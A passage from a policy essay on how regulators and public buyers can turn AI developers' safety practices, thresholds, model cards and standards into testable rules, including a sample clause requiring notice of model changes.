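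The opposite mistake is to require every developer to copy the most impressive practice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) compares its automated attack system with its bug bounties, which could inspire a rule that every provider's internal testers must outperform its bounty hunters. Few companies have enough bounty hunters for a useful comparison, and a company could pass by running a poor bounty. Similarly, Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, which a small company may be unable to afford. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. The screening test does this based on the model instead of the company's size, so a small company with a dangerous model still has to do the rest of the compliance work.

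Copying a threshold without the reason for it is a harder mistake to notice. Google DeepMind recommends "security level 2+" for protecting the weights of a model at its CBRN level. This is the second level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company recommends it because it considers the people who would gain most from such a model unlikely to be able to steal it from a well-protected company. That reason doesn't apply to a model that helps a well-funded team create a new weapon, for which Anthropic recommends roughly level 4. A drafter who copied "2+" into a rule for all biological weapons would misjudge who might steal some of the models it covers.

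Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The current text refers to expertise that only a few hundred specialists have. If a rule had borrowed the earlier wording and recorded the reason for it, the rule's owner could now judge whether to make the same change.

A drafter who tries to avoid these mistakes can end up with a rule too vague to test. The requirements that Khuu and colleagues extracted from OpenAI's card include "GPT-5 shall be fair", which rests on a single benchmark. Nine of the 22 compare the model only with its predecessors, for example by requiring fewer hallucinations (confident false statements). Such a requirement can be tested, but it sets a different standard for each developer. A company whose last model made things up 20 per cent of the time would pass at 15 per cent, while one that went from 2 to 3 per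 cent would fail. The researchers worded the requirements themselves, using one card, but a drafter who turned the card's claims into rules would face the same problem.

### What existing frameworks can contribute

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, which saves drafters much of the first step. But such comparisons go out of date. One edition lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Drafters can use the comparison to find relevant passages, but they should quote from the companies' current policies.

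NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more useful for the second step. Published in 2023, it organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and a 2024 supplement on generative AI lists help with biological weapons among the risks. It names no provider, so it still applies if a company withdraws its own document. But it is voluntary and deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so a company can follow it carefully and still release a model that the regulator would consider dangerous.

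A company can fail an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The auditor checks whether the company has a working system for identifying and treating its AI risks. The company may leave out controls from the standard's list if it justifies the omission. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that someone is responsible for AI risk and keeps records, but not that a particular filter works.

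Control catalogues are more specific. The AI Controls Matrix, published in 2025 by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas. The list is vendor-neutral, so a buyer can copy a relevant objective without promoting any company's product. Most such objectives require only that a safeguard exist and be maintained, so the buyer still has to specify how well it must work and who will check it.

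In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy large language models to ask for an acceptable use policy, model or system cards, guidance for users and a way to report problems. Almost any provider can supply these, so the request alone does little to separate good products from bad ones. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. If well-tested and badly tested models are both almost certain to have a card, having one is almost no evidence that a model was well tested.

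The contents of those cards would help a buyer only a little more. Chae and colleagues found safety-related information for 376 models and an acceptable use policy for 106. The first figure probably overstates how much the cards offer, since the team searched for keywords, which can appear in a bare warning that a model "may generate harmful content". Cards often included such warnings without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. The cards also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether a developer had trained its model on another model's outputs, so a buyer can't tell where the model's behaviour comes from.

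Chae and colleagues want cards for open models to cover a model's origins and its behaviour under realistic misuse. They also want licences to include the use policy, because common open-source licences leave little room for restrictions on use. A buyer can already request the same information in its tender and reject a card that omits it.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has proposed a template that comes closest to turning one developer's practice into a general requirement. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) recommends that the customer and the supplier fill in a system card together. Its headings cover the mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and requirements that need repeated checks. Separate guidance would explain what counts as strong enough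 evidence, trained staff would review that evidence, and the contract would require the supplier to be open. The completed card would therefore cover one customer's use of the system, unlike a provider's own card, which is meant for all customers.

Powell and Oswald based the proposal on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, and recommended trials before wider use. The proposal assumes the customer has some bargaining power. If the supplier won't cooperate, the customer has to collect the evidence alone. A town library can't do that, though a security service probably can. Smaller buyers may do better with a few short clauses they can check themselves.

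### An ordinary buyer's rule: notice of model changes

Suppose the agency bought Orrin Chat based on Halden Lab's test. If Orrin Labs replaces the model in March, the test results will no longer describe the product, and staff may not notice the change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business customers dated versions of their models and announce in advance when they will retire old ones. The function of this practice is to give customers time to test a new version before they depend on it. It mostly concerns the model itself, though, and a supplier can change a product just as much by altering its filter or the standing instructions that the model receives. The agency's clause should follow the function:

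"The supplier must give 30 days' written notice before it replaces or retrains the model, or changes its filters or standing instructions. During that time the agency may test the new version and keep using the old one. If an urgent security fix makes notice impossible, the supplier must report the change within two working days."

As proof, the agency could require a version label in the record of every answer and rerun 200 saved questions each month. If the product usually gets about 190 right and an unannounced change lowers its accuracy to 85 per cent, the score will fall to about 170. Chance typically moves such a score by about five questions, so the agency would almost certainly notice. A fall to 93 per cent would lower the score by only four questions, which could easily be chance. The reruns can therefore check the labels but can't replace them.

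A supplier of open-weight models can meet this clause easily. If the agency runs its own copy, the model doesn't change until the agency installs a new file, and a hash confirms which file it has. If a contractor runs the model, the contractor gives the notice. The clause would still apply if all three large providers deleted their retirement policies.

The notice period is the part of the requirement most likely to exclude small firms. Many of them build on a larger provider's model and can't promise 90 days' notice if they receive only 60. Thirty days is enough for an agency that has test questions ready, and extending the period to 90 wouldn't help other agencies much.

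### Holding providers to their own frameworks or to an external standard

The draft biological rule sets an external standard, whereas California's SB 53 holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach partly as a way to produce evidence for later rules. If companies try different methods and disclose the results, regulators can learn which methods work before making any compulsory.

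An external standard could also lock in the wrong test. Anthropic says in its current policy that nobody can yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A regulator writing in early 2025 might well have chosen the quick tests of biological knowledge that later proved inconclusive for Anthropic. Because every company would have to use the official test, a bad one could mislead all of them instead of just one.

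The case for an outside standard is that a company can rewrite its own framework, choose an easy pass mark and then judge its own result. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. Google DeepMind writes that its security recommendations will work only if the whole field applies them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

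These statements are only partly against the companies' interests, because established firms can afford to comply with rules that keep newcomers out. But the companies' main reason is sound. Someone who wants a weapon will look for the least careful provider, and the other companies' frameworks don't bind that provider. Even if Anthropic kept every unilateral commitment that Williams and Freund list, it would protect people only from misuse of its own models.

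Whether to require one developer's practice of every developer should depend mostly on whether outsiders can test the outcome. For biological misuse, three companies already describe similar people and a similar harm, and outsiders can attack a filter or run a trial. An external minimum seems justified there, with each provider free to choose how to meet it. There is no agreed test for the danger that people lose control of an AI, so holding companies to their own frameworks and making them publish their reasons is probably the best a regulator can do for now.

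Where a provider has its own framework and a new standard also applies, the regulator should enforce whichever is stricter. Otherwise, a provider whose framework exceeds the new standard could weaken it to the minimum.
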